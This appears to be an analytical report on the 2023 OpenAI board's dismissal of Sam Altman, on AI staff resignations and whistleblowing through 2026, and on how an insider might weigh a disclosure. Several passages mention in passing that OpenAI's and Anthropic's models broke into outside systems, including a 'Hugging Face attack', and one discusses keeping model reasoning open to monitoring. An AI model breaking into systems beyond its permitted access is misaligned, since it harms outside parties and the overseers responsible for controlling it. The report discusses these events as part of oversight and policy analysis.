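Some of the allegations had been checked more thoroughly than others. Murati testified to one under oath at the trial, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026), and thezvi summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting of several others.

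| Allegation about Altman | How a director could know | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| He launched ChatGPT without telling the board | Toner found out from screenshots on Twitter | It was a year old, and she was used to hearing little |
| He said the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Toner looked into it herself | The account comes through a newspaper |
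| He told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave the board | McCauley knew that she had not said so | It relies on Sutskever's report of the conversation |
| He told Murati that the legal department had excused a model from safety review | Murati heard him say it | Sutskever never asked the lawyer concerned |
| His former employer, the investment firm Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Lightcap told Murati, who told Sutskever | It was third-hand, nobody checked, and the firm's co-founder Paul Graham has since denied it |

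McCauley knew what she had said without relying on the memo. If Sutskever's account of that conversation was accurate, Altman had misled one director about another to remove a third. Thezvi thinks this alone was enough reason to dismiss him. This incident and the safety approvals that Toner checked gave the directors good reason to doubt what Altman told them, even if they disregarded the hearsay in the memo.

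Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He spoke of misunderstandings, and some of the incidents could be misunderstandings when considered individually, since a busy executive can garble a message. But Toner said the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one event.

But Sutskever already thought Altman should go when he gathered the material showing this pattern, and nearly all of it came from one colleague. He did not speak to the lawyer, Lightcap or the head of human resources, all of whom appeared in the memo. Asked why not, he said that it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested other people the directors might want to interview, but he did not know whether anybody had interviewed them. By 2025 he regarded second-hand knowledge as a reason to investigate further.

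A fair inquiry would also have heard Altman's side. WilmerHale found that the directors gave him no opportunity to address their concerns.

A board doesn't need the kind of proof that a criminal court does, though. Directors who depend on a chief executive's reports can't oversee the company if those reports are unreliable, whether through deceit or carelessness. So there is still a case for removing Altman even if his denial is true. Schizer applied a similar standard when Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. He said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

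Some people think the evidence required the board to remove Altman. Thezvi argues that either the directors had a duty to dismiss him or they are lying about what happened. But even if the directors' accounts are accurate, a formal warning or an outside investigation could have been an acceptable response instead. WilmerHale took a middle position, finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". If that is right, the directors could properly have either dismissed him or kept him.

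The firm had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, so its view deserves respect. But OpenAI published only a short summary, and the directors who commissioned the review held their seats because of the deal that brought Altman back. Evidence that has emerged since then seems to support the same conclusion, though it perhaps justifies a little more sympathy for the old board.

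### Was removal the best option?

If nothing compelled the directors to remove Altman, they needed some reason to think that doing so would turn out better than the alternatives. They could have confronted him and set conditions, or hired a law firm to investigate before they voted.

Either course would have alerted Altman, and the four directors had reason to fear that. Toner had published a paper that October that implicitly criticized OpenAI, and Altman had been trying to get her off the board. Sutskever had supported her departure at one point. If any one of the four had changed sides, the board would have split three to three.

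Suppose the directors assigned a value of 100 to a lasting removal of Altman, 0 to carrying on as before, and −60 to a failed attempt in which they lost their seats. If p is the probability that the removal lasts, a sudden dismissal has an expected value of 100p − 60(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 37.5%. Suppose also that confronting Altman would have led either to better supervision, worth 30, or, with probability q, to him using the warning to drive them out, worth −60. Confronting him then has an expected value of 30(1 − q) − 60q. If q is 50%, sudden dismissal is better than confronting him when p is above about 28%. If q is 10%, p has to be above about 51%.

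So a director who was very afraid of Altman's response could reasonably have preferred to surprise him, even with poor odds of success. But the directors do not seem to have thought their odds were poor. WilmerHale found that they did not expect to destabilise the company, and Sutskever said he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way.

The directors could have seen at the time that this was a bad estimate. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's money and computing power and could afford to hire everyone who left. Newspapers had reported in October that staff would soon be able to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, so employees stood to lose a lot of money if it became unstable. The directors only needed to foresee that Microsoft might take Altman's side and that many staff might follow him, though almost nobody would have predicted that more than 750 people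 would sign the letter, and knowing the outcome makes the revolt look more predictable than it was.

The directors also seem not to have agreed on how bad the worst outcome would be. Sutskever recalled that, at a meeting after the dismissal, executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but thought it "definitely" was not at the time. For a director who preferred the company's collapse to its survival under Altman, a mass resignation would not have been a failure, and the −60 would be the wrong number. The directors could reasonably disagree about this, but they should have discussed it before voting.

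The directors also had no fallback. That weekend they held a call with Anthropic, a rival company, about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever couldn't say which side had approached the other. He opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as more supportive, but the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

Removing Altman may still have been the best option in expectation, but removing him without preparation is much harder to defend. Another week spent lining up a successor and writing down the reasons would have improved the odds of success. Waiting would have carried some risk of a leak, but Sutskever had already been thinking about the removal for a year.

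### What the directors told Murati and the staff

Hardly anyone defends how the board handled the dismissal. Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience in board matters, and thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to go, says the directors botched it. Their most damaging choice was to say so little, though their secrecy before the vote is a separate issue from their silence after it.

Before the vote, the directors had reason to keep their plan secret, because a single conversation could have lost them their majority. That reason no longer applied once Altman was out on Friday afternoon, yet they gave the staff only one vague sentence about candour. On Sunday they added that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again gave no examples.

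The board may have withheld its reasons to protect Murati. According to thezvi, the board members were counting on her support but felt unable to reveal that much of their information had come from her. He points out that this does not explain why they kept their reasons from Murati herself.

The record is less clear than that. Murati testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, but early on the Monday she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". Perhaps they told her too late, or she did not find the reasons good enough. Toner was more critical of Murati. She said Murati wanted the board to legitimise the decision and did not see that her own public support would do so. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati never told her team that her complaints had contributed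 to the decision.

Both accounts could be largely true, and either way the directors treated Murati badly. She had complained about Altman's management because she wanted him to lead better. They used her complaints to help remove him as chief executive without first asking whether she would support that, then made her responsible for the consequences. Fear that she would warn Altman would have been a reason not to ask her, but also a reason to doubt the plan, since it depended on her support.

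The staff had a grievance too, because four directors, most of whom they rarely saw, had put their jobs and savings at risk and wouldn't explain why. The silence was also a strategic mistake. Altman's allies could offer an explanation while the directors withheld theirs, and employees who might have accepted a documented case against him were not given one.

Within days, readers of the forum LessWrong argued about the dismissal in the comments on *Dialogue on the Claim* (2023), a debate between the AI safety researcher John Wentworth and a critic. A commenter called Ben said the dismissal looked dishonourable and that he opposed it whatever its effects. He thought the directors could have shown Altman a list of five documented deceptions, given him three months' notice, and made the list available to any employee who asked. He believed that accepting a board seat includes a promise to use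 its power with care.

Lukas, another commenter, replied that three months would greatly help a truly manipulative executive. He argued that if the board was right about Altman, an out-of-control chief executive could harm many more people than discourtesy to one man would. A third commenter added that Altman had taken the job knowing the board could remove him if it stopped trusting him.

Lukas and the third commenter seem right about notice, at least if the directors' fear of Altman was well founded. But Lukas also agreed that people who act first must justify themselves afterwards. The directors failed to do that, and fear of Altman's countermoves doesn't excuse them.

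### Did the episode make AI safer?

Wentworth and his critic mainly debated whether the firing and its immediate aftermath had reduced existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. They wrote while Altman and much of the staff seemed to be moving to Microsoft.

Wentworth thought this was good news. He expected the people keenest to race towards AGI to follow Altman to Microsoft, where bureaucracy would make them far less productive. What was left of OpenAI would either close or concentrate on safety research, taking the company that had arguably been in the lead out of the race and giving everyone more time. He admitted that the directors should have given their reasons, but he thought the damage to their reputation was trivial compared with that benefit.

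Wentworth's critic doubted nearly every step. He argued that Microsoft might give Altman more money and fewer restraints, and that Google might feel threatened and speed up. People who worried about AI would also look inept and untrustworthy. If researchers later found a way to make AI safer that cost companies money, the companies might ignore it because of who was recommending it. Wentworth asked how much this raised the probability of catastrophe, and his critic declined to give a figure.

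Commenters raised other doubts. One who worked at GitHub said its owner, Microsoft, mostly let it run itself. Others feared that a split would spread OpenAI's technical knowledge to more companies, or that Altman would return with a board that cared less about safety. In a poll, 31 readers rejected Wentworth's claim and only a few accepted it. According to a note added to the dialogue 36 hours later, his model had quickly lost credibility.

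Altman never moved to Microsoft, so nobody learned whether its bureaucracy would have slowed him down. The larger prediction, that OpenAI would drop out of the race, was wrong. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to CBS News.

Later evidence better supports the fear about the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's safety preparations, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". By the end of 2024, the company had dissolved her team and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Sutskever, whom one commenter had wanted in charge of a leading AGI project, left in May 2024.

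The dismissal may not have caused all this. Campbell also described a gradual shift from research towards commercial products, which might have ended both teams anyway. Thezvi describes the departures as a purge that followed Altman's victory, which is plausible for some of them but hard to prove. After WilmerHale's review, the new board set up a whistleblower hotline, which was at least one small gain for future insiders.

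The reputational damage is the hardest effect to measure. Some technology workers became more hostile to anyone who talked about AI safety, as a commenter had warned. Yet California passed SB 53 less than two years later, so the hostility did not block every safety proposal. Outsiders also learned that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect when an investor can hire his staff, which is useful to know before relying on such a board in an emergency.

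On balance, the episode probably didn't reduce the risk, since the main benefit Wentworth expected never came and OpenAI lost directors who took safety seriously. This judgement covers the whole sequence, including Altman's counterattack, and a better-prepared dismissal might have gone differently. Campbell's choice is also evidence against Wentworth's view. She told the jury that she had backed Altman's return only because she feared her colleagues would otherwise go to Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She may have been wrong about Microsoft, but she knew her colleagues much better than anyone on the forum did.

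## What have AI insiders' warnings, resignations and disclosures achieved?

Few insiders can vote on who runs their company. Most can only object, leave or disclose information, and since 2024 a growing number of AI staff have done so in public. A few of them made a company drop a particular policy, but it is much harder to tell whether any of them made AI safer.

### OpenAI in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He risked losing his vested equity (the shares he had already earned) by refusing to sign an exit agreement that barred former staff even from saying it existed. He later gave the details to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, who broke the story that May. Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms or take back their equity. Kokotajlo kept his shares, which he had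 expected to lose.

There is strong evidence that he and Piper caused this retreat. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019, it dropped them about a week after her article, and Altman's apology was about those documents. But the change only let former staff speak freely. It did not directly change how OpenAI trained or tested its models.

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned the same week that Piper published. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported that he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI announced a new board committee on safety later that month, though the row over exit agreements could explain that just as well. It also broke up Leike's team, which was probably easier once both leaders had gone. By August, Fortune had named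 eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman. Some of them may have followed Leike's example, but they may also have left for better offers.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published the "Right to Warn" letter. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so they presumably thought signing openly was risky. The next year California passed SB 53, which gave the signatories part of what they had asked for. Given the resemblance, the letter probably had some influence on the law. However, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, contained whistleblower protections before the letter appeared, so legislators might have written similar rules anyway.

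OpenAI and Leopold Aschenbrenner disagree about why it dismissed him from its Superalignment team in April 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo calling the company's defences against foreign spies badly inadequate, and that managers reprimanded him for sending it to directors. OpenAI later accused him of leaking because he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers. He said he had first removed anything sensitive from the document, and that the company told him it had dismissed him, rather than warned him, because of the memo. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure and disputed his description of its security.

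Outsiders cannot easily check either account, and there is no good public evidence that the memo improved OpenAI's security. The dismissal did not ruin Aschenbrenner, who two months later published a long series of essays on AGI that was widely read in the industry, and then started an investment firm.

Others left publicly over the next two years. Steven Adler quit OpenAI and called the race towards AGI a risky gamble, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril", but he did not say exactly why he was leaving, as Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted. In the same week Zoë Hitzig announced in the New York Times that she had resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Tech Brew (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI amid its deal with the Pentagon,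 Gizmodo reported. There is little sign that any of these exits changed what a company did. Even a sympathetic manager would have struggled to act on Sharma's letter, since he made no specific request.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 with a long thread on X, in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said that people at Anthropic had, but were racing anyway because they expected any rival who won the race to be less careful.

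Coxon mostly disclosed opinions held inside the companies. He wrote that senior people who sounded measured in the press admitted in private that they were afraid. He did not reveal a concealed test result or a broken rule. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he never claimed the companies' safety work was fake, only that it was inadequate under so much pressure. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but was worried about what it would do later.

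*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Axios later reported over 115 million views. These figures overstate the number of readers, since one person can account for several views and many people scroll past. Nolan writes that Coxon posted on Monday, but Huamani and The Next Web say Tuesday. Monday seems to be a mistake, since an AFP report carried by The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), gives the date as 8 September, which was a Tuesday.

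Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that shares start to vest after six. (International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that he was at OpenAI until July, which would make his stay even shorter.) Giving up the equity made him more believable, because sceptics often dismiss talk of extinction as advertising for a powerful product, and he no longer gained if Anthropic's value rose.

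But he still owned shares in OpenAI. At an event at Stanford in November, he called them "blood money" and said he liked money, which drew ridicule. A few days later he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard. He also said he felt "fine" after two months of attention, though his interviewer thought the attention had been hard on him.

### Colleagues who stayed

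Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what staff believe. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority. Both kept their jobs. Neither endorsed everything Coxon said, and Hubinger thought Anthropic was "trying its best", according to The Next Web.

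Their posts are the clearest effect of Coxon's resignation, because both men were openly responding to him. Someone who has just resigned may misjudge or exaggerate what his colleagues think, but here two senior colleagues confirmed his account under their own names. Financial Express later misreported Hubinger's personal estimate of a chance above 10% as a warning from Anthropic itself.

Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*. Signing was fairly safe for a junior researcher whose own boss had signed. But the agreement between staff and executives was limited, because the signatories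 asked for the *option* of buying time and did not commit any company to using it. Nolan links the companies' pauses in training partly to such concerns among staff and partly to break-ins by their own models.

### The October dismissals and David Robinson's essay

In October, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, who had been raising concerns inside the company about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. A week before the dismissals, security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI and the researchers still disagree about what the three had done, so nobody can confidently say they were dismissed for raising concerns.

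Their open letter of 8 October is easier to assess. In it, they urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to honour its promise to let outside safety monitors in (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company answered with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It agreed that preserving the ability to monitor advanced models needs a commitment from the whole industry, itself included. OpenAI's leaders wrote this in direct reply to the letter, which almost certainly prompted it. According to Financial Express, they also said they were already finalising contracts with outside assessors, so those contracts can't be credited to the letter.

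Despite this modest gain, Wang feared that her former colleagues would now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If she is right, the episode may have left outsiders knowing less overall.

David Robinson also left a senior job at OpenAI that autumn and explained why in The Atlantic. He had helped draft the company's framework for managing severe risks and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Financial Express. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quoted him calling his resignation "something of a cliché" and himself the latest in "a parade of former colleagues".

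Robinson asked for more than Sharma did. He wanted AI companies to bring in safety experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and to hold off on much more capable systems until new science could show that they would behave safely when unobserved. OpenAI replied that it already paused training or held models back when necessary, and that it was working with more outside evaluators. Both practices began before his essay, and so far the evidence that it changed anything at OpenAI is weak.

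### What has changed since September?

Members of Congress responded to Coxon within a day. Senator Ted Cruz called his thread "highly concerning", and Senator Bernie Sanders repeated his own call for a pause. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post with getting three senators from opposite sides of the debate behind one bill, which years of hearings had not done. That seems too generous, because Cruz and Sanders had each already been working on AI legislation, according to International Business Times. Representative Ted Lieu described the post as "exhibit number 739" for a bill he already supported, which suggests it did little to change his mind.

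There is better evidence for a smaller effect in New York. Julie Menin, the speaker of the city council, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October while members considered a package of AI safety bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). It is very unlikely that she would have invited a little-known pretraining researcher if he had left quietly.

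The most important change may be that AI companies are letting outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise.

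Neither company has stopped building more powerful models, which is what Coxon most wanted to slow down. OpenAI had released two more, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Anthropic went ahead with the largest stock market flotation ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Coxon spent the first day of trading outside Anthropic's headquarters, where protesters were calling for a ban on AI that builds its own successors.

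### Why the order of events doesn't show the cause

Altman made his promise four days after Coxon's post, but a lot else was happening at the time, so the post may not have caused it.

| 2026 | Incidents and company decisions | Insiders' acts | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI and Anthropic reveal that their models broke into outside systems, and pause some work; METR reports on the Hugging Face attack | Over 1,300 staff sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Cruz and Sanders work on separate AI bills |
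| September | Both companies promise to embed evaluators | Coxon resigns; Hubinger and Marks support parts of his warning | Members of Congress respond; companies agree to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement |
| October | OpenAI defends dismissing three researchers | The three publish their letter; Robinson publishes his essay | New York's council considers AI bills |
| November | OpenAI signs with four assessors; Anthropic goes public | Coxon speaks at Stanford and joins a protest | Senators call for action on AI |

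It is hard to tell what a warning achieved when an earlier event may have caused both the warning and the change that followed. Coxon told Axios that the summer's incidents had made the danger evident. They also alarmed the companies and gave politicians a reason to act, so the companies might have promised embedded evaluators even if Coxon had stayed in his job. He seems to have recognized this himself. In the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down.

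Two acts with equally prompt results can deserve very different amounts of credit, as some invented percentages illustrate. Suppose that after the summer there was already a 60% chance of these promises by the end of September, and that Coxon's post raised it to 70%. In 100 such situations, the promises would follow the post in 70, but in 60 of those they would have come anyway. Assuming the post never discouraged a company from making them, the chance that it made the difference is 10/70, or about 14%. In Kokotajlo's case, if OpenAI had only a 2% chance of dropping its exit terms that month without the story, and a 90% chance with it, the chance that the story made the difference is 88/90, or about 98%.

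Company documents can help show why a company acted. According to thezvi, OpenAI said its November agreements fulfilled its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. This suggests that political pressure led to the agreements, although companies do not always give their real reasons. Public alarm about Coxon's warning may also have helped make politicians want an accord.

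Leike and Sharma resigned before Coxon and drew much weaker responses, although Leike was far more senior and Sharma had led a team at Anthropic. The break-ins most likely explain the difference, because they had made the danger easier to believe. But Coxon also wrote more plainly than Sharma, gave up equity, and had the support of serving colleagues within a day or so, all of which may have contributed. Perhaps the break-ins and the resignation each had more effect because of the other. If so, assigning Coxon a percentage of the result makes little sense, but we can still ask what would have happened without him.

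### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

AI cases are few and recent, so evidence from other fields is useful. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. For each case, they read interviews and news reports for an hour and a half to three hours and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the disclosure and the likely motives.

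Where the sources lacked information, the share is a range. For example, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and the education of another 5 was unknown, so the share with a postgraduate degree is between 50% and 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Financial motive | 27% |
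| First report went to someone outside | 50% |
| Last report went to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost the job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

Many whistleblowers had both a moral motive and a grudge. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to say their motives were high-minded, so Beri and Baker also looked at what other people involved had said. They still had to judge motives from published accounts, which are not always a good guide to what someone was thinking.

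The retaliation figures suggest that an insider should expect trouble, but perhaps not ruin. They may overstate the risk to whistleblowers in general, since a dismissal or a death threat helps make a case famous. The AI insiders who resigned are also unusual, because some hold valuable shares and other companies or nonprofits are keen to hire them.

The study does not give a success rate. Every whistleblower in it had eventually succeeded, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, because failed reports rarely get onto public lists. This is a bigger problem than the small sample, because collecting even 3,000 cases in the same way would not fix it. Suppose 1,000 insiders report something and 100 of them succeed. If one in five successes and one in a hundred failures become well known, a list of known cases will contain 20 successes and 9 failures. A reader of that list would put the success rate at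 69%, when it is 10%.

### Better evidence on effectiveness

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, runs a whistleblower programme. In the 2024 financial year the programme received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or about one award for every 530 tips, according to figures that Beri and Baker cite. This ratio is a poor estimate of the success rate, since the awards were mostly for tips from earlier years and a tip can be useful without earning one. It does show how unrepresentative the famous cases are. The few good tips can still matter a great deal, and the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

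Other researchers have started with cases of wrongdoing rather than with whistleblowers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, quit under pressure or had to accept very different duties. Andrew Call and colleagues (2018) found that enforcement actions for false accounts led to larger fines and longer prison sentences when there was a whistleblower. But this may be partly because whistleblowers are drawn to the worst cases.

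Applying these results to AI is risky. A fraud investigator who receives a tip can look for a false entry in the accounts and then punish someone. Coxon gave the public a forecast about conduct that was mostly legal, and no agency could fine Anthropic even if he was right. Among the AI cases, Kokotajlo's had the clearest result, and it is also the most like an ordinary disclosure because he exposed a document that OpenAI was embarrassed to defend.

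However, lists of known cases understate what quieter acts achieve. If a researcher's memo persuades her manager to drop a dangerous method, no newspaper reports it and nobody adds her to a list of whistleblowers. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) examined nearly two million internal reports at American companies and found that firms whose staff used internal channels more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay smaller settlements in later years. Well-run firms may be better at encouraging reports, so the channels may not explain the whole difference. But an insider who has read only about Kokotajlo and Coxon will probably underrate what she could achieve with a memo.

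## Can an insider estimate the expected outcome well enough to act on it?

Suppose the training run is now four weeks away and the researcher has read everything she can find about earlier warnings. She has a handful of cases, most of them disputed, and she needs to estimate the odds in her own case.

The insider first has to list her options. Besides leaking and keeping quiet, these should include modest acts, such as writing another memo, and waiting two weeks before she does anything else. Leaving out a good option can do more damage than misjudging a probability, because an act that is better than silence may still be much worse than one she never considered. She then has to compare each option with what would happen if she didn't take it, which is harder than it sounds.

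### What difference does leaving make?

Suppose her work on monitoring is worth 30 a year, on whatever scale she likes. If she resigns and the company replaces her with somebody whose work is worth 24, the loss is 6 a year, not 30.

This is the replaceability argument, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours once promoted and later qualified. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. She saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would probably have taken the job. But she may still make a significant difference, because the hospital might have found nobody else at that salary, and its first choice was probably better than the runner-up.

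The researcher's resignation can also leave a gap in the job her replacement came from. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised what he called the Simple Analysis, which compares a worker only with the person who would replace her, for ignoring the chain of replacements that follows. If the researcher's successor leaves a university post where the successor's work was worth 20, and the university can't fill it, the loss from the resignation is 26 instead of 6. The researcher has to weigh that loss against whatever good she does in her next job.

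*Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* points out that in an ordinary vacancy, the next-best candidate would probably have similar values and skills. But after a protest resignation, the company may prefer a successor who worries less, or may not want one at all. OpenAI broke up Jan Leike's team after he left, and in a case like that the loss could be close to the full 30.

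If an engineer's work makes dangerous models more capable, leaving does good rather than harm, but only to the extent that her replacement is slower or worse at the job. 80,000 Hours rejects the argument, which some people make, that they may as well stay because somebody else would do the harm anyway. Part of its reason is that most non-consequentialist theories forbid harming a person even if that person would be harmed regardless. For example, it is still wrong to shoot someone whom a hitman is about to shoot.

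People also disagree about how much an insider's work is worth, even before accounting for what a replacement would do. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* suggests that some roles in these companies may be among the best for reducing risk. But *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds substantially, and that a binding agreement might stop her from taking any important discovery elsewhere.

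If an insider resigns, her public statement is harder to replace than her daily work, because her successor can run the same tests but is unlikely to make a similar statement.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a disclosure has probability p of prompting a correction worth 100, and probability q of ending safety staff's access to future plans, which is worth −40. Both could happen, or neither. The expected value is 100p − 40q.

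If p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, the expected value is 10 − 8 = +2, so disclosing is slightly better than doing nothing. If p = 0.05, it is 5 − 8 = −3, and she should keep quiet. With q at 0.20, disclosing is better than doing nothing only if p is above 0.08.

No insider can measure p that finely. Even with a record of 20 disclosures just like hers, the researcher would expect one correction if the true rate was 5% and two if it was 10%. She would see exactly two about 19% of the time at the lower rate and 29% at the higher one, so she could hardly tell from two corrections which rate was right. She has no such record anyway, and relying on the famous cases would lead her to overestimate how often disclosures succeed.

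The other numbers are no firmer. If losing access is worth −60 instead of −40, the first result becomes 10 − 12 = −2.

She can often improve her prospects more by changing what she does than by refining her estimates. For example, leaving the technical method out of a report to the Attorney General might lower q to 0.05. The expected value would then be 5 − 2 = +3, even with p at 0.05. But officials might ignore a report that left out too much, and if p fell to 0.01, the expected value would be 1 − 2 = −1.

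She also has to include effects on other insiders. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Safety researchers should take public stance*, who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, said they would probably quit if large fractions of people at other companies felt the same way, but they didn't think enough people did. A resignation could change that belief. Colleagues who stay can also add weight to a warning, as two of Coxon's did. In the example, a 10% chance that colleagues' support adds another 50 would raise the expected value by 5, from −3 to +2. But a 10% chance that the best safety staff resign in sympathy, leaving nobody competent to monitor the run, could cancel that gain.

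### When is it worth waiting?

Because the researcher can't take back a disclosure, she has a reason to wait if she might learn something useful.

Suppose q is 0.20 and she thinks p is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.05. Her average is 0.075, so disclosing today has an expected value of 7.5 − 8 = −0.5. Suppose also that in two weeks she will learn which figure is right from the board's response to her memo. If p is 0.10 she will disclose, for an expected gain of 2, and if it is 0.05 she will do nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = +1, which is better than disclosing now or deciding today never to disclose.

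However, a correction may be worth less in two weeks, when the company has spent more on the run and is less willing to change it. If the correction's value falls from 100 to 80, disclosure is worth 0.10 × 80 − 8 = 0 even in the favourable case, and she gains nothing by waiting. If it falls further, she will have lost the chance to disclose usefully.

Waiting is also dangerous if she can't tell when it will be too late to act. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that nobody can know where the precipice is. That seems a little too strong for her case, since she knows the date of the training run. But she doesn't know whether the danger would begin with training, with the first internal use of the model, or not at all, so she should set a date for deciding rather than wait until she feels sure.

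### Effects nobody can foresee

The calculation so far ends at a correction or a loss of access, but those would have consequences too. The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that consequentialism can't guide us because we don't know most of the consequences of our actions. This problem is known as cluelessness.

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells the story of Johann Kühberger, a boy who reportedly saved another boy, said to be Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube. The rescue was kind, but it may have led to millions of deaths, which Kühberger could not have foreseen.

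Ordinary acts can have consequences just as large. In Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), a person stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them conceive a child later that day. The delay almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, who goes on to affect many more people. Posting a letter to the Attorney General would presumably also change which children are born.

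Greaves shows why all these effects probably don't cancel out. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent side effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their total will be about 80 away from zero on average, and this distance tends to grow with the number of effects. Knowing about a foreseeable benefit of 1 would then barely help us judge whether the act turned out for the best.

This is a serious problem for fact-relative consequentialism. According to a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Lenman's argument implies that if consequentialism were true, it would be almost impossible to know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust.

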